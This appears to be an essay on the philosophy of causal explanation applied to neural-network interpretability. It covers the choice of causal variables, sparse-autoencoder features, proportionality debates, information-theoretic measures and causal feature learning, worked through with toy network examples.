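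When a circuit fails on some prompts, a researcher can either state the condition on which the generalisation depends or find a generalisation that holds more widely. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) call the first guidance and the second breadth, and treat them as separate virtues of explanation. Doctors provide guidance when they replace "high cholesterol causes heart disease" with a claim about low-density cholesterol. If a gene makes people take risks, "the gene causes risk-taking" has more breadth than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", which holds only where there is somewhere to jump. They argue that, on Hitchcock and Woodward's definition, only guidance adds depth. For the boxes task, guidance would mean restricting the claim to questions about the first object, and breadth would mean finding a description of the mechanism that holds for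 all eight positions.

### Statistical guarantees over a stated range

Asiaee proposed a way to make the range explicit in 2026, which he calls certified interventional fidelity. The researcher first chooses a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions. The quantity to estimate is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π,

where Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one test, such as the fraction of behaviour that a patch restores. The method then puts a confidence interval around the average score.

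Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the results look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. With 2,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, a standard bound for a sample size fixed in advance gives a margin of about 0.03, and the corresponding bound for repeated checking gives 0.07. A version that uses the low variation in the scores reduced the margin to about 0.005 for circuits on the indirect-object task. With this version, he needed 357 tests to certify that a circuit of 13 heads restored at least 95 per cent of the behaviour on average.

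The result can depend heavily on Π. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping only the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. He then replaced some of those units' activations with values from another image and checked whether the simplified and original networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when he replaced each activation with probability 0.1, but only 68.9 per cent with probability 0.5. Calling the simplification "99 per cent faithful" would be misleading without the replacement probability.

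A certified average doesn't establish invariance or stability throughout the range. A circuit that works perfectly on 95 per cent of prompts and fails completely on the rest still averages 0.95. A high average doesn't imply depth either, since Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit scored well on both tasks. Asiaee says that his method doesn't establish whether the chosen score captures the mechanism.

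### Fragile relations that are still true

A relation that holds only in special circumstances may still explain a particular case. If someone drops a sheet of paper from a tall building, it lands where it does because they dropped it, although a slightly different wind would have carried it elsewhere. According to Blanchard and colleagues, interventionists require the generalisation in a minimally adequate explanation to hold in only some circumstances, as long as these include the actual ones. Pressing the pedal explains why a car accelerated, even though it would have done nothing if the pedal had been disconnected.

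This objection seems right as far as truth is concerned. Rai and colleagues' circuit for the first object fails on the eighth, but that does not make it a worse account of how the model handles questions about the first. A network is also deterministic, so even a very fragile effect is repeatable under exactly the same conditions. It would be a mistake, though, to present the circuit as the way the model handles the whole task.

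Stability still affects how useful an explanation is. Woodward discusses David Lewis's example of a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job in another city, where they meet a partner and start a family. A descendant's death depends on the letter, since without it the descendant would never have existed. But most people find it odd to say that the letter caused the death, because so many small changes would have broken the chain. Woodward thinks such judgments depend more on whether the effect would still follow if the cause occurred in other circumstances than on whether removing the cause would still prevent the effect. If he is right, researchers who want to show that a component's role is stable should activate it across many prompts as well as ablate it.

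He also describes how to make a fragile relation easier to understand. Suppose Billy promises to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, he throws the rock, and the bottle shatters. The connection between the scratch and the shattering seems mysterious until we learn of the promise and the throw, and each link is less fragile than the whole chain. Similarly, if adding a comma to a prompt flips a model's answer, the comma made the difference even if it would have no effect in any other prompt. A researcher can explain the flip better by finding an activation that the comma changed and that affects the answer in the same way across many prompts.

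## Choosing the causal variables in a network

Nothing in a network marks which of its quantities we should treat as variables. Mueller and colleagues list whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons and directions that span several neurons as candidates. A researcher who examines only single neurons may miss an activation that affects the answer in the same way across many prompts. But a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to test, and to find a direction, researchers have to train an additional model, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

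The choice of variables matters because it can change what counts as a cause. Woodward discusses a train that can reach the station by either the left or the right track, and takes the right. Suppose we use one variable for each track and hold the left one at its actual value (no train). Whether the train arrives then depends on the variable for the right track, so the train's being on that track is an actual cause of its arrival. If we instead use a single variable with the values "left" and "right", changing it makes no difference to the arrival, because the train reaches the station either way.

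Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, objects that Woodward's 2003 version of interventionism does not effectively constrain the choice of variables. Her concern is how much detail an explanation should contain, but the same problem arises when choosing between two equally detailed descriptions.

### Woodward's criteria

In 2016, Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables. He considers variables good if they help achieve the goal of causal explanation. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists seven of these criteria. Woodward also sees some value in variables with few causal relations among them.

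We can apply the criteria to neurons and to the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation a as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a learned direction of length 1 and each f, the strength of that feature, is zero or positive. A common training method penalises both the error of the approximation and the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active on any input. The researcher chooses the number of features and the size of the penalty.

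| Criterion | Neurons | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear what setting the variable would involve | Yes, each is one number in the network | Only once we decide what to do with the approximation error |
| Setting it has unambiguous effects | Yes, on a given input | Only if we specify the edit, since different edits can produce the same strength |
| We can change it independently of the others | Yes, within a layer | Not always, if there are more features than dimensions |
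| Given its direct causes, it is independent of everything it doesn't affect (the causal Markov condition) | Yes, because the direct causes fix its value | Can fail, because whatever the features leave out may affect several later ones |
| Relations are close to deterministic | Exactly deterministic | Approximately |
| Relations are stable across backgrounds | Often not, if a neuron responds to unrelated things | Better, if the features work as intended |
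| The graph shows the real dependencies | Yes, if it includes every neuron | It may omit some |
| There are few causal relations | No, a neuron usually feeds into the whole next layer | Fewer on any one input, if few features are active |

Neurons do better on the criteria about clean intervention, and features may do better on stability and sparseness, so choosing between them requires deciding how much each criterion should count. Features also have a disadvantage that the table omits. Mueller and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as correlational, so researchers have to test separately whether the network uses the features these autoencoders find, just as they do with the results of probes.

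Independence is a particular problem for features. In the earlier example with features along u, w and w − u, adding both u and w − u to an activation is the same edit as adding w, so even a full description of the edit doesn't determine whether it changed one feature or two.

### Ambiguous manipulations

A variable can look like a reasonable cause and still not have a definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. In the example, the probability of heart disease is as follows:

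| | Low LDL | High LDL |
|---|---|---|
| Low HDL | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| High HDL | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Total cholesterol is medium when one kind is high and the other low. Setting it to medium therefore gives a probability of heart disease of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal this ambiguity, because it would produce a single figure for whichever drug or diet the researchers used.

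In the two-unit network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, the instruction "set h1 + h2 to 3" is ambiguous in the same way. Setting (h1, h2) to (2,1) gives y = 0, while setting it to (3,0) gives y = 3. Someone who only watched the network run would not see this ambiguity, because the sum takes only the values 0, 1 and 3 on the four possible inputs, and each value always occurs with only one output.

Dong (2022) emphasises in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that whether the ambiguity matters depends on the effect. If the network had a second output equal to h1 + h2, both ways of setting the sum to 3 would give that output the same value, so the sum would be a good causal variable for it. Spirtes and Scheines describe a similar case in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but not on another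 disease that only HDL causes. So whether a variable is a good choice depends on the effect being explained.

Researchers who edit activations have to supply exact numbers, so the experiment itself is never ambiguous, but their summary of the result can be. In the earlier example with two features 60 degrees apart, the summary "raising the first feature by 1 raises the output by 0.5" is true of the fat-handed edit but false of the repaired one.

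Aggregate variables can also mislead researchers who observe a system without intervening on it. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider a researcher who records total cholesterol and two diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. The diseases are independent in the population but correlated among patients with the same total cholesterol. A standard search algorithm therefore wrongly classifies total cholesterol as a common effect of the diseases. Casini and colleagues suggest detecting this mistake by separating the data into independent sources of variation. In this example, total cholesterol has no source of its own, which suggests that it is a combination of other variables. Network researchers are less likely to mistake an effect for a cause because they can see how the network's components are connected.

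### One system with two causal graphs

Total cholesterol discards information, because the sum doesn't determine its two components. But causal conclusions can change even when a new set of variables keeps all the information. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* starts with a system in which A causes B, with B = 3A plus a background term, then describes it with the variables C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. C and D determine A and B, so both descriptions contain the same information. In the new description, however, the single arrow from A to B becomes a loop in which C and D each depend on the other. Their background terms are also correlated, although they have no hidden common cause.

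*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear causal models in general, where Eberhardt considers the difficulty widespread. The title refers to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The word applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" could define "green" in an equally roundabout way. Eberhardt asks how far interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between sets of causal variables.

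We can describe the hidden layer of the two-unit network with h1 and h2, or with p = h1 − 2·h2 and q = h2. We can translate back with h1 = p + 2q and h2 = q.

| | Using h1 and h2 | Using p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Output | y = h1 − 2·h2 | y = p |
| Direct causes of y in the layer | h1 and h2 | p only |
| Raising h2 (or q) by 1, with the other variable fixed | y falls by 2 | y stays the same |

In the last row, q and h2 are the same number, yet that number is a cause of y when paired with h1 and not when paired with p. Raising h2 by 1 with h1 fixed lowers p by 2, which changes y. Raising q by 1 with p fixed requires raising h1 by 2, which cancels the effect on y. So whether h2 affects y depends on which other variable is held fixed.

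Spirtes gives a similar case with two independent variables that are each 0 or 1, and a third that indicates whether they differ. We can change the third variable by flipping either of the first two while holding the other fixed, and neither choice is more natural.

Interventions can't decide between the two descriptions of the two-unit network. Every intervention on p or q is also an intervention on h1, h2 or both, and the two descriptions predict the same output for all of them. The fact that we can change each neuron locally is only a weak reason to prefer the neurons. Spirtes considers this reason in the case of two particles in different places, where it is easy to move one and leave the other alone. He thinks it has little force in most sciences, since variables such as intelligence and personality don't occupy separate regions. In a computer, a program can set q while holding p fixed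 by changing h1 by twice the change in h2, which takes only one more line of code.

Simplicity is a clearer guide in some cases than in others. It favours A and B over C and D, because one arrow is simpler than a loop. It is less clear in the two-unit network, where p has the simpler relation to the output but the neurons have the simpler relation to the inputs. Each neuron applies the max function once, while p = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) applies it twice.

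We have some reason to single out the neurons as variables here, because the max function acts on each of them separately. We would have no such reason in a purely linear layer, because we could replace its coordinates with any reversible linear mixture of them, adjust the weights on either side, and get exactly the same outputs. The residual stream of a language model is close to this case, since components mostly read from it and write to it through weighted sums.

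### Feature splitting

If neurons have no special status in the residual stream, researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to look for the right variables, but the settings they choose affect how many features it finds and how fine-grained those features are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes this problem, known as feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023. Researchers have no principled way to decide between the resulting sets of features.

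A small example shows how a feature can split when an autoencoder has more features available. Suppose that two coordinates of the residual stream have the values (5, 1) on text about cats, (5, −1) on text about dogs and (0, 0) on everything else. Cats and dogs are equally frequent, and the penalty on feature strengths is small. An autoencoder with only one feature does best with the direction (1, 0), which is active for both animals and does not distinguish between them. With two features, it can replace this single pet feature with one direction for cats, (0.98, 0.20), and another for dogs, (0.98, −0.20).

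| Features learned | Squared error | Sum of strengths on cat text |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 1 | about 5 |
| Cats; dogs | about 0 | about 5.1 |
| Pets; what distinguishes cats; what distinguishes dogs | about 0 | about 6 |

The autoencoder would not recover the pet feature even if it had room for a third feature. The set in the last row describes the activations no more accurately than the cat and dog features do, and its penalty is higher because two features are active at once.

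The split affects causal claims. Suppose a later component computes y from the first coordinate alone. This component responds to pets, so dogs would produce the same y as cats. But a researcher who removes the cat feature on a text about cats, and sees y fall from 5 to 0, might infer that the component responds specifically to cats. The feature for pets gives a more stable generalisation about y. The distinction between cats and dogs does matter for a component that uses the second coordinate.

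### Whether there is one correct decomposition

Feature splitting looks like a failure if we assume that a network has one true set of features, an assumption that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects. The paper finds it in much of the field's language, such as talk of "ground truth" features and of carving networks at their joints. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A neuron's firing is a simple activity within one mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The best one may depend on whether we want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

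The comparison with biology works well for the pets example, where the finer features fit inside the coarser one. It works less well for p and q, which cut across the neurons at the same level of detail. They are neither parts of the neurons nor wholes made from them. The paper also allows for cross-cutting models that serve different aims, but nested mechanisms give little support to that part of its view.

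Rice accepts Woodward's criteria within their scope, but points out that scientists also build models for purposes other than causal explanation. Whatever their purpose, they can only choose among variables that their measurements, data and mathematical techniques let them use, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". He concludes that we should call a variable the best available rather than the best without qualification.

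In interpretability research, measurement hardly limits the choice of variables, since researchers can read every activation, but their search methods do. They find many directions partly because their tools look for directions, which is a good reason not to infer that networks are built out of them. Being easy to find is also only a weak reason to choose a variable, because an easily found variable can be as misleading as total cholesterol.

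A realist about features can reply that feature splitting may reveal more about autoencoders than about networks. In the pets example, the later weights act on the first coordinate whatever the autoencoder learns, and the feature for pets disappeared only because of the penalty on strengths. The realist can therefore look for features in what later components respond to. Woodward also denies that his approach makes causation relative to our interests. We choose the goal of causal explanation, but the system determines which variables serve it.

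A more ambitious realist could follow the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman, whose view Rice discusses. Batterman argues that certain intermediate-scale variables are natural for describing materials because a theorem of statistical physics gives them a special role. Rice replies that most sciences have no such theorem. Feature realists would need a comparable result, such as a proof that training leads networks of a certain kind to organise their activations around particular variables.

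However, looking at what later components read may not yield a single set of features. Suppose one component reads the first coordinate, another reads the second, and a third reads their sum. If our variables are the two coordinates, the third component has two causes and the others have one each. If they are the first coordinate and the sum, the second component has two causes instead. No pair of variables gives all three components a single cause. The realist can still insist that what each component reads is a fact about the network, and that all of these descriptions must agree with that fact.

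## Proportionality and how specific a cause should be

A researcher who has settled on a variable still has to decide how precisely to describe its value. Stephen Yablo illustrated the problem in 1992 with Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that she pecked because the target was scarlet, or because it was red.

Yablo prefers "red" because he thinks a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (2024) sets out his definition. A property is *enough* for an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the property taken a different specific form. It is *required* if a more general property would not have been enough. Red is enough, since Sophie would also have pecked at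 crimson, and it is required, since she might not have pecked at a bright colour that wasn't red. Scarlet is enough but not required.

In 2010, Woodward restated the requirement in terms of variables and their values. We should be able to tell from the cause variable when each value of the effect occurs, and the cause variable should have no alternative values that leave the effect unchanged. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this requirement, but one with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails it because "not scarlet" covers both crimson, which Sophie pecks at, and blue, which she ignores.

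Some philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, treat proportionality as a condition for a causal claim to be true. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats it as a merit of explanations. On his view, "scarlet caused the peck" is true, because changing the target to blue would have prevented the peck, but it omits the fact that other reds would also have produced it. Woodward's view seems right. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a variable X whose values 3 and 22 both give Y = 6. If X was in fact 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 merely because 22 would have done the same.

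In the two-unit network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, the four inputs produce three hidden states. States (0,0) and (2,1) both give an output of 0, and (1,0) gives 1. When the input is (1,1), the hidden state (2,1) is too specific a cause of the output 0, since (0,0) would also have given 0. A proportionate cause is that the number of active inputs is even.

That verdict holds only for states that ordinary inputs produce. A researcher can also set the units to (4,2), which gives y = 0, or to (2,0), which gives y = 2. Across all the states a researcher could impose, y is 0 exactly when h1 is twice h2, and it doesn't matter whether h1 is even.

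### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality either fails to favour coarse causes or favours causes that are far too coarse. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Interventionism accepts any variable that has at least two values.
2. Woodward's 2010 requirement asks only for a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect.
3. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan has this match, since Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The requirement therefore gives us no reason to prefer red.
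4. To exclude this variable, we could also require the cause's values to be exhaustive, so that they cover every way in which the effect or its absence might come about.
5. But Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" is more exhaustive than red and not red.
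6. The strengthened requirement therefore favours the broadest possible cause, which tells us almost nothing about what happened on this occasion.

Ecologists might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. The strengthened requirement implies that they should instead cite, as a single cause, that there was either a rise in foxes, a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake.

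Franklin-Hall then asks whether stability could favor red alone over the long list. A red target works only in the light, and food may work only if the air carries its smell, so the list depends on more background conditions than red alone does. But we can build these conditions into the cause, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air, and so on". No scientist would use the resulting variable, even though it is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics.

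Both halves of the objection apply to neural networks. A patch between two matched prompts tests a variable with only two specific values, like scarlet and cyan. If we run the two-unit network on (1,1) and patch in the hidden state from (1,0), we compare only the hidden states (2,1) and (1,0). These states match the outputs 0 and 1 perfectly, but the experiment doesn't show that the hidden state (0,0) would also give 0. At the other extreme, we could explain why a language model wrote "Mary" by saying that it was in one of the states that make it write "Mary".

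### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward accepts that his 2010 wording fails on the scarlet and cyan example. In his new version, he compares true causal claims about the same effect and, other things being equal, prefers those that show more fully what the effect depends on. The claim about scarlet and cyan does worse than the claim about red because it leaves out every other colour.

He answers the charge of emptiness by distinguishing variables from their values. An experimenter can change the target's colour and separately decide whether to tickle Sophie, and a blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not of the tickling. Colour and tickling are therefore separate variables, and we can answer more what-if questions by relating each to pecking than by combining them. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, notes that this reply still needs precise criteria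 for counting causal pathways. In the two-unit network, the wiring provides these criteria, since h1 and h2 each have their own connection to y.

However, the new requirement no longer favours coarse causes. Christopher Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook which can hold 20 pounds. We can explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, or equally well by giving its exact weight and adding the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. Likewise, "the state is (2,1)" together with the equation for y explains the output as fully as "the count is even" does. Woodward agrees and concludes that proportionality permits coarse variables without requiring them.

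In his view, *conditional irrelevance* justifies leaving out the details. Suppose a coarse variable and some detailed variables all make a difference to an effect. The detailed variables are conditionally irrelevant if, once an intervention has fixed the coarse variable, changing them in ways that preserve its value makes no difference to the effect. For example, if we fix the temperature and volume of a dilute gas, rearranging its molecules almost never changes the pressure. In the two-unit network, the exact state is conditionally irrelevant once we fix whether the count is odd or even, provided we consider only states that inputs produce. Fixing h1 alone is not enough, because y still depends on h2.

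This shows that a coarse explanation can be as good as a detailed one, but Franklin-Hall asked whether it could be better. Woodward thinks we shouldn't demand that it be better. He compares only explanations that someone has produced, and in most sciences nobody can produce the fully detailed one. For example, Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows.

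Neural networks are unusual because researchers have the detailed equations and can calculate any answer they want from them. Woodward allows that someone can produce a derivation that no human can follow. By his criteria, a complete printout of a network's operations seems to be no worse an explanation than a short description of its algorithm. Anyone who thinks the short description is better needs a different argument.

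### The coarsest cause with a definite effect

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* defines the proportional cause as the coarsest variable whose values each have a determinate effect. Borrowing from a machine-learning method for constructing coarse variables, the paper starts with a space of detailed states, such as all the hues, and groups together those that would have the same effect if we brought them about. "Not scarlet" has no determinate effect because it covers both crimson and cyan, which have different effects. Scarlet and cyan each have a determinate effect, but so do red and not red, which are coarser.

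The paper argues for the coarser claim because it is more informative. If Sophie pecks at every red target and no others, then she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, but the reverse doesn't follow. This is a good reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet rather than cyan", but not to prefer it to a complete list of hues and their effects, which also entails the claim about red.

The choice of state space raises the problem of emptiness again. If the space contains only colours, red is the proportional cause. If it also contains tickling, "not red" no longer has a determinate effect, because someone might tickle Sophie while she looks at a blue target. The coarsest variable with determinate effects is then Franklin-Hall's long list. In a deterministic system, this variable has exactly one value for each value of the effect, so we can always describe its values as "the states that produce this output".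 Franklin-Hall mentions Molière's joke about explaining drowsiness by opium's power to cause sleep. To avoid such an explanation, we need to describe each group of states without referring to its output, for example as "an even number of active inputs".

Other philosophers would restrict which states we may group together. One proposal in the survey is to balance proportionality against naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real division in the world. According to the survey, this would probably not give the right answers. For example, physicists might discover that only red and yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon. If a pigeon pecks at red and yellow objects but its eyes don't respond to that difference, the discovery does not make "red or yellow" a better explanation of its pecking.

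Michael Strevens instead requires the grouped states to produce the effect by similar processes. In the two-unit network, "the count is even" groups states that produce 0 by different processes. State (0,0) gives 0 because neither unit is active, while (2,1) gives 0 because h2 cancels the count from h1. So "the state is (2,1)" may not be too specific after all if we want to know how the network arrived at 0.

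### The inquirer's aims

On another view, the right amount of detail depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, suggest that people often choose a simpler description even when it loses some causal information. Suppose smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years carried a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking another brand. A fully proportional cause would distinguish the brands, but someone who only wants to avoid cancer can ignore the difference and not smoke.

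Kinney had earlier proposed a test for when such a loss is acceptable. By this test, the coarse description is good enough for a person if, before choosing what to do, they would pay no more to learn the cause's exact value than to learn its coarse value.

In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward finds this mostly plausible but doubts that there is one correct way to trade information against other goals. He also denies that every coarse description involves such a trade. In the gas example, physics shows that the lost information is negligible, whatever anyone's aims are.

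Internal states are usually harder to group by their effects in a language model than in a gas. A model's activations vary continuously, so two states will seldom give the next word exactly the same probability. If we grouped only states with identical effects, nearly every state would be in a group of its own. We therefore have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, and this depends on our aims. Once we have set a tolerance, though, the network determines whether a proposed grouping meets it, so the result is not arbitrary.

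### Measuring proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, use information theory to compare coarse and detailed causes. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If I is the number of bits by which setting the cause reduces our uncertainty about the effect, then

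proportionality = I / H(cause and effect together)

specificity = I / H(effect)

Proportionality is 1 when the values of the cause and effect match one to one. Specificity here measures control over the effect, not the amount of detail. It is 1 whenever the cause fully determines the effect, even if the description of the cause includes unnecessary detail.

The table gives both measures for the two-unit network, with y as the effect and the four inputs equally frequent.

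| Description of the cause | Proportionality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hidden state | 0.67 | 1 |
| Whether the count of active inputs is odd or even | 1 | 1 |
| Whether any input is active | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Proportionality rises as we remove irrelevant detail from the description of a cause, then drops when we remove detail that matters. Gebharter and Eronen show that specificity never rises as we make the description coarser, because a coarse variable can't carry information about the effect that the detailed one lacks.

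Merging a cause's values can also change the two measures in opposite directions. In one of their examples, a cause has four equally frequent detailed values. The effect's probabilities given these values are 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Merging the first two values into one and the last two into another raises proportionality from 0.069 to 0.085, but it lowers specificity from 0.195 to 0.158 because we can no longer tell the 0.5 case from the 0.8 case.

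Gebharter and Eronen judge an explanation by how well it answers what-if questions about the effect, which they think specificity measures. They conclude that a coarse explanation can be as good as a detailed one but never better, and that proportionality is irrelevant to how good an explanation is. This conclusion supports Woodward's modest position. Their argument won't persuade someone who thinks irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse, because that person would deny that answering what-if questions is all that counts.

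The scores also depend on which inputs we include. If the input (0,0) never occurred, the exact hidden state would match the output one to one and score 1 for proportionality. A narrow set of prompts can therefore make an overly specific description look proportional, just as testing Sophie only with scarlet and cyan would.

### How finely to describe the effect

We can't say how much detail a cause needs until we have chosen which effect to explain. Woodward accepts that this choice partly reflects the investigator's interests, and thinks any theory of explanation has to allow for that.

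Suppose a language model can output only "Mary" or "John", and one of its components sets d, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The probability of "Mary" is then 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

| d | Probability of "Mary" | Top word | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.97 | Mary | A name |
| 1 | 0.73 | Mary | A name |
| −1 | 0.27 | John | A name |

If we want to explain the exact probability, the proportional cause is the exact value of d. If we want to explain the top word, the proportional cause is whether d is above or below zero. If we want to explain why the model writes a name, d is not a cause, because no intervention on d changes whether the model writes one.

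This explains part of the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups. The disputed patch greatly changed how strongly GPT-2 small preferred one name but had little effect on which name it preferred, so each group could be right about the effect it was interested in.

A cause can also have several effects that call for different amounts of detail. Hitchcock points out that the weight of a picture affects whether it falls, whether he can lift it, and how much it costs to ship. One variable for the exact weight is more useful than a separate coarse variable for each effect. The same reasoning supports using finer variables in a language model, where many later components may use the same activation.

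### One behaviour at three levels

We can describe modular addition in Nanda and colleagues' small transformers in terms of a single neuron, directions in activation space, or the algorithm. The simplified network for addition modulo 4 represents the sum as a point (r1, r2) and chooses the answer whose point is closest in angle. For 0 + 3, the point is (0,−1) and the answer is 3.

| Explanation | Why is 3 the top answer? | Why do the four answers have these exact scores? |
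|---|---|---|
| One unit: r1 is 0 | Too little | Too little |
| Two directions: the point is (0,−1) | More than enough | Just enough |
| Algorithm: the summed angle is within 45° of the point for 3 | Just enough | Too little |

Setting r1 to 0 doesn't determine whether the answer is 1 or 3, because that depends on r2. The exact point determines the answer but includes detail that makes no difference to it. A small rotation changes the scores but not the top answer, so an explanation of the scores needs both coordinates.

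A single neuron is likely to explain even less in the published networks, which use several circles at once. The algorithm-level account is therefore the best of the three for explaining why the network gives a particular answer, but we need the directions to explain how confident the network is. The neuron-level account is useful mainly for predicting what would happen if that neuron failed.

We can't use proportionality to determine whether the algorithm-level account is true. "The sum leaves a remainder of 3" is a perfectly proportional cause of the answer 3 both in this network and in the one that uses 16 hidden units as a lookup table, but the claim about angles is true only of this network.

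## Learning coarse causal variables from activations

We could describe a coarse cause as "red" or "an even number of active inputs" because we already understood the pigeon and the network. Causal feature learning constructs coarse variables from detailed data, so nobody has to think of them first. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed it in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) to find out what in an image makes a person, an animal or a neuron respond, when the data consist only of pixels.

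### Grouping states by their effects

Let T be the response. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)),

where man(I = i) means replacing the image with i and leaving everything else alone. The classes are the values of the macro-variable. Total cholesterol could not be such a variable for heart disease, because a medium total covers states with different effects.

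We could instead group images by observed association, putting i and j together if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). Chalupka and colleagues give an example in which the two groupings differ. Two hidden coin tosses determine which bars an image contains. If the first coin lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and if the second does, it has a horizontal bar. The response depends on the horizontal bar and on the first coin itself. The vertical bar has no effect on the response but predicts it, as a barometer predicts a storm. The probabilities below come from Eberhardt's slides, *Causal Macro Variables*.

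| Bars in the image | Probability of the response when observed | Probability when an experimenter draws the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both | 1 | 0.83 |

When an experimenter draws the image, the first coin still lands heads half the time, so the probability of 0.83 is the average of 0.67 and 1. The images therefore fall into two classes under intervention, compared with four under observation.

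### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In this example, we can form each causal class by merging observational ones. The Causal Coarsening Theorem says that this is almost always possible. In symbols, for any two states x₁ and x₂,

P(T | x₁) = P(T | x₂) implies P(T | do(x₁)) = P(T | do(x₂)),

except in a set of probability distributions that has measure zero, as a line does within a plane. The theorem assumes that the variables are discrete and that the effect does not feed back into the cause. It also needs a condition on confounding, because the first published version contained an error. The corrected version, which Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) restate in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, covers distributions that share the same causal classes and the same grouping of states by how probable the hidden common cause makes them.

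The proof relies on the fact that two states with different effects can look alike in observational data only if the probabilities satisfy an exact equation. Suppose the first coin and the horizontal bar each raised the probability of the response by exactly 0.5. The response would then occur for half of the images with only a vertical bar and half of those with only a horizontal bar, although drawing these images would produce the response with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. Any difference between the two influences would make the observed probabilities differ.

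Knowing that coincidental equalities have measure zero is less reassuring than it sounds, because non-trivial macro-variables also have measure zero. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges this, since such variables require many different states to have exactly the same effect. Anyone who uses the method therefore has to assume that some exact equalities hold because a real macro-variable exists, while ruling out others as coincidences.

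### The learning procedure

The theorem saves experiments. The procedure for images has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of the response for each image from ordinary observations, and group the images into observational classes.
2. Pick one image from each class and measure its effect in an experiment.
3. Label every image in the class with that effect.
4. Train a neural network to predict the label from the pixels.

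For the bars, this takes four experiments instead of one for every possible image. Chalupka and colleagues then improve the network by testing it. They pick an image and a label other than its own, search for the most similar image to which the network assigns that label, and try the new image on the real system. They add the result to the training data and repeat.

In the first round with the bars, almost 40 per cent of these altered images failed to have the intended effect. After 20 rounds, about 6 per cent failed, and the program had learned to add or remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones. The early failures are a warning for interpretability research, because the network had learned from ordinary images and made many mistakes on the unusual ones its own search produced.

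In a second experiment, the program altered handwritten digits until people saw a different digit, or no longer saw the original one. In each round, five online workers judged each of 10,000 altered images. The error fell over successive rounds, but the alterations grew larger, because changing what people see requires changing whole strokes.

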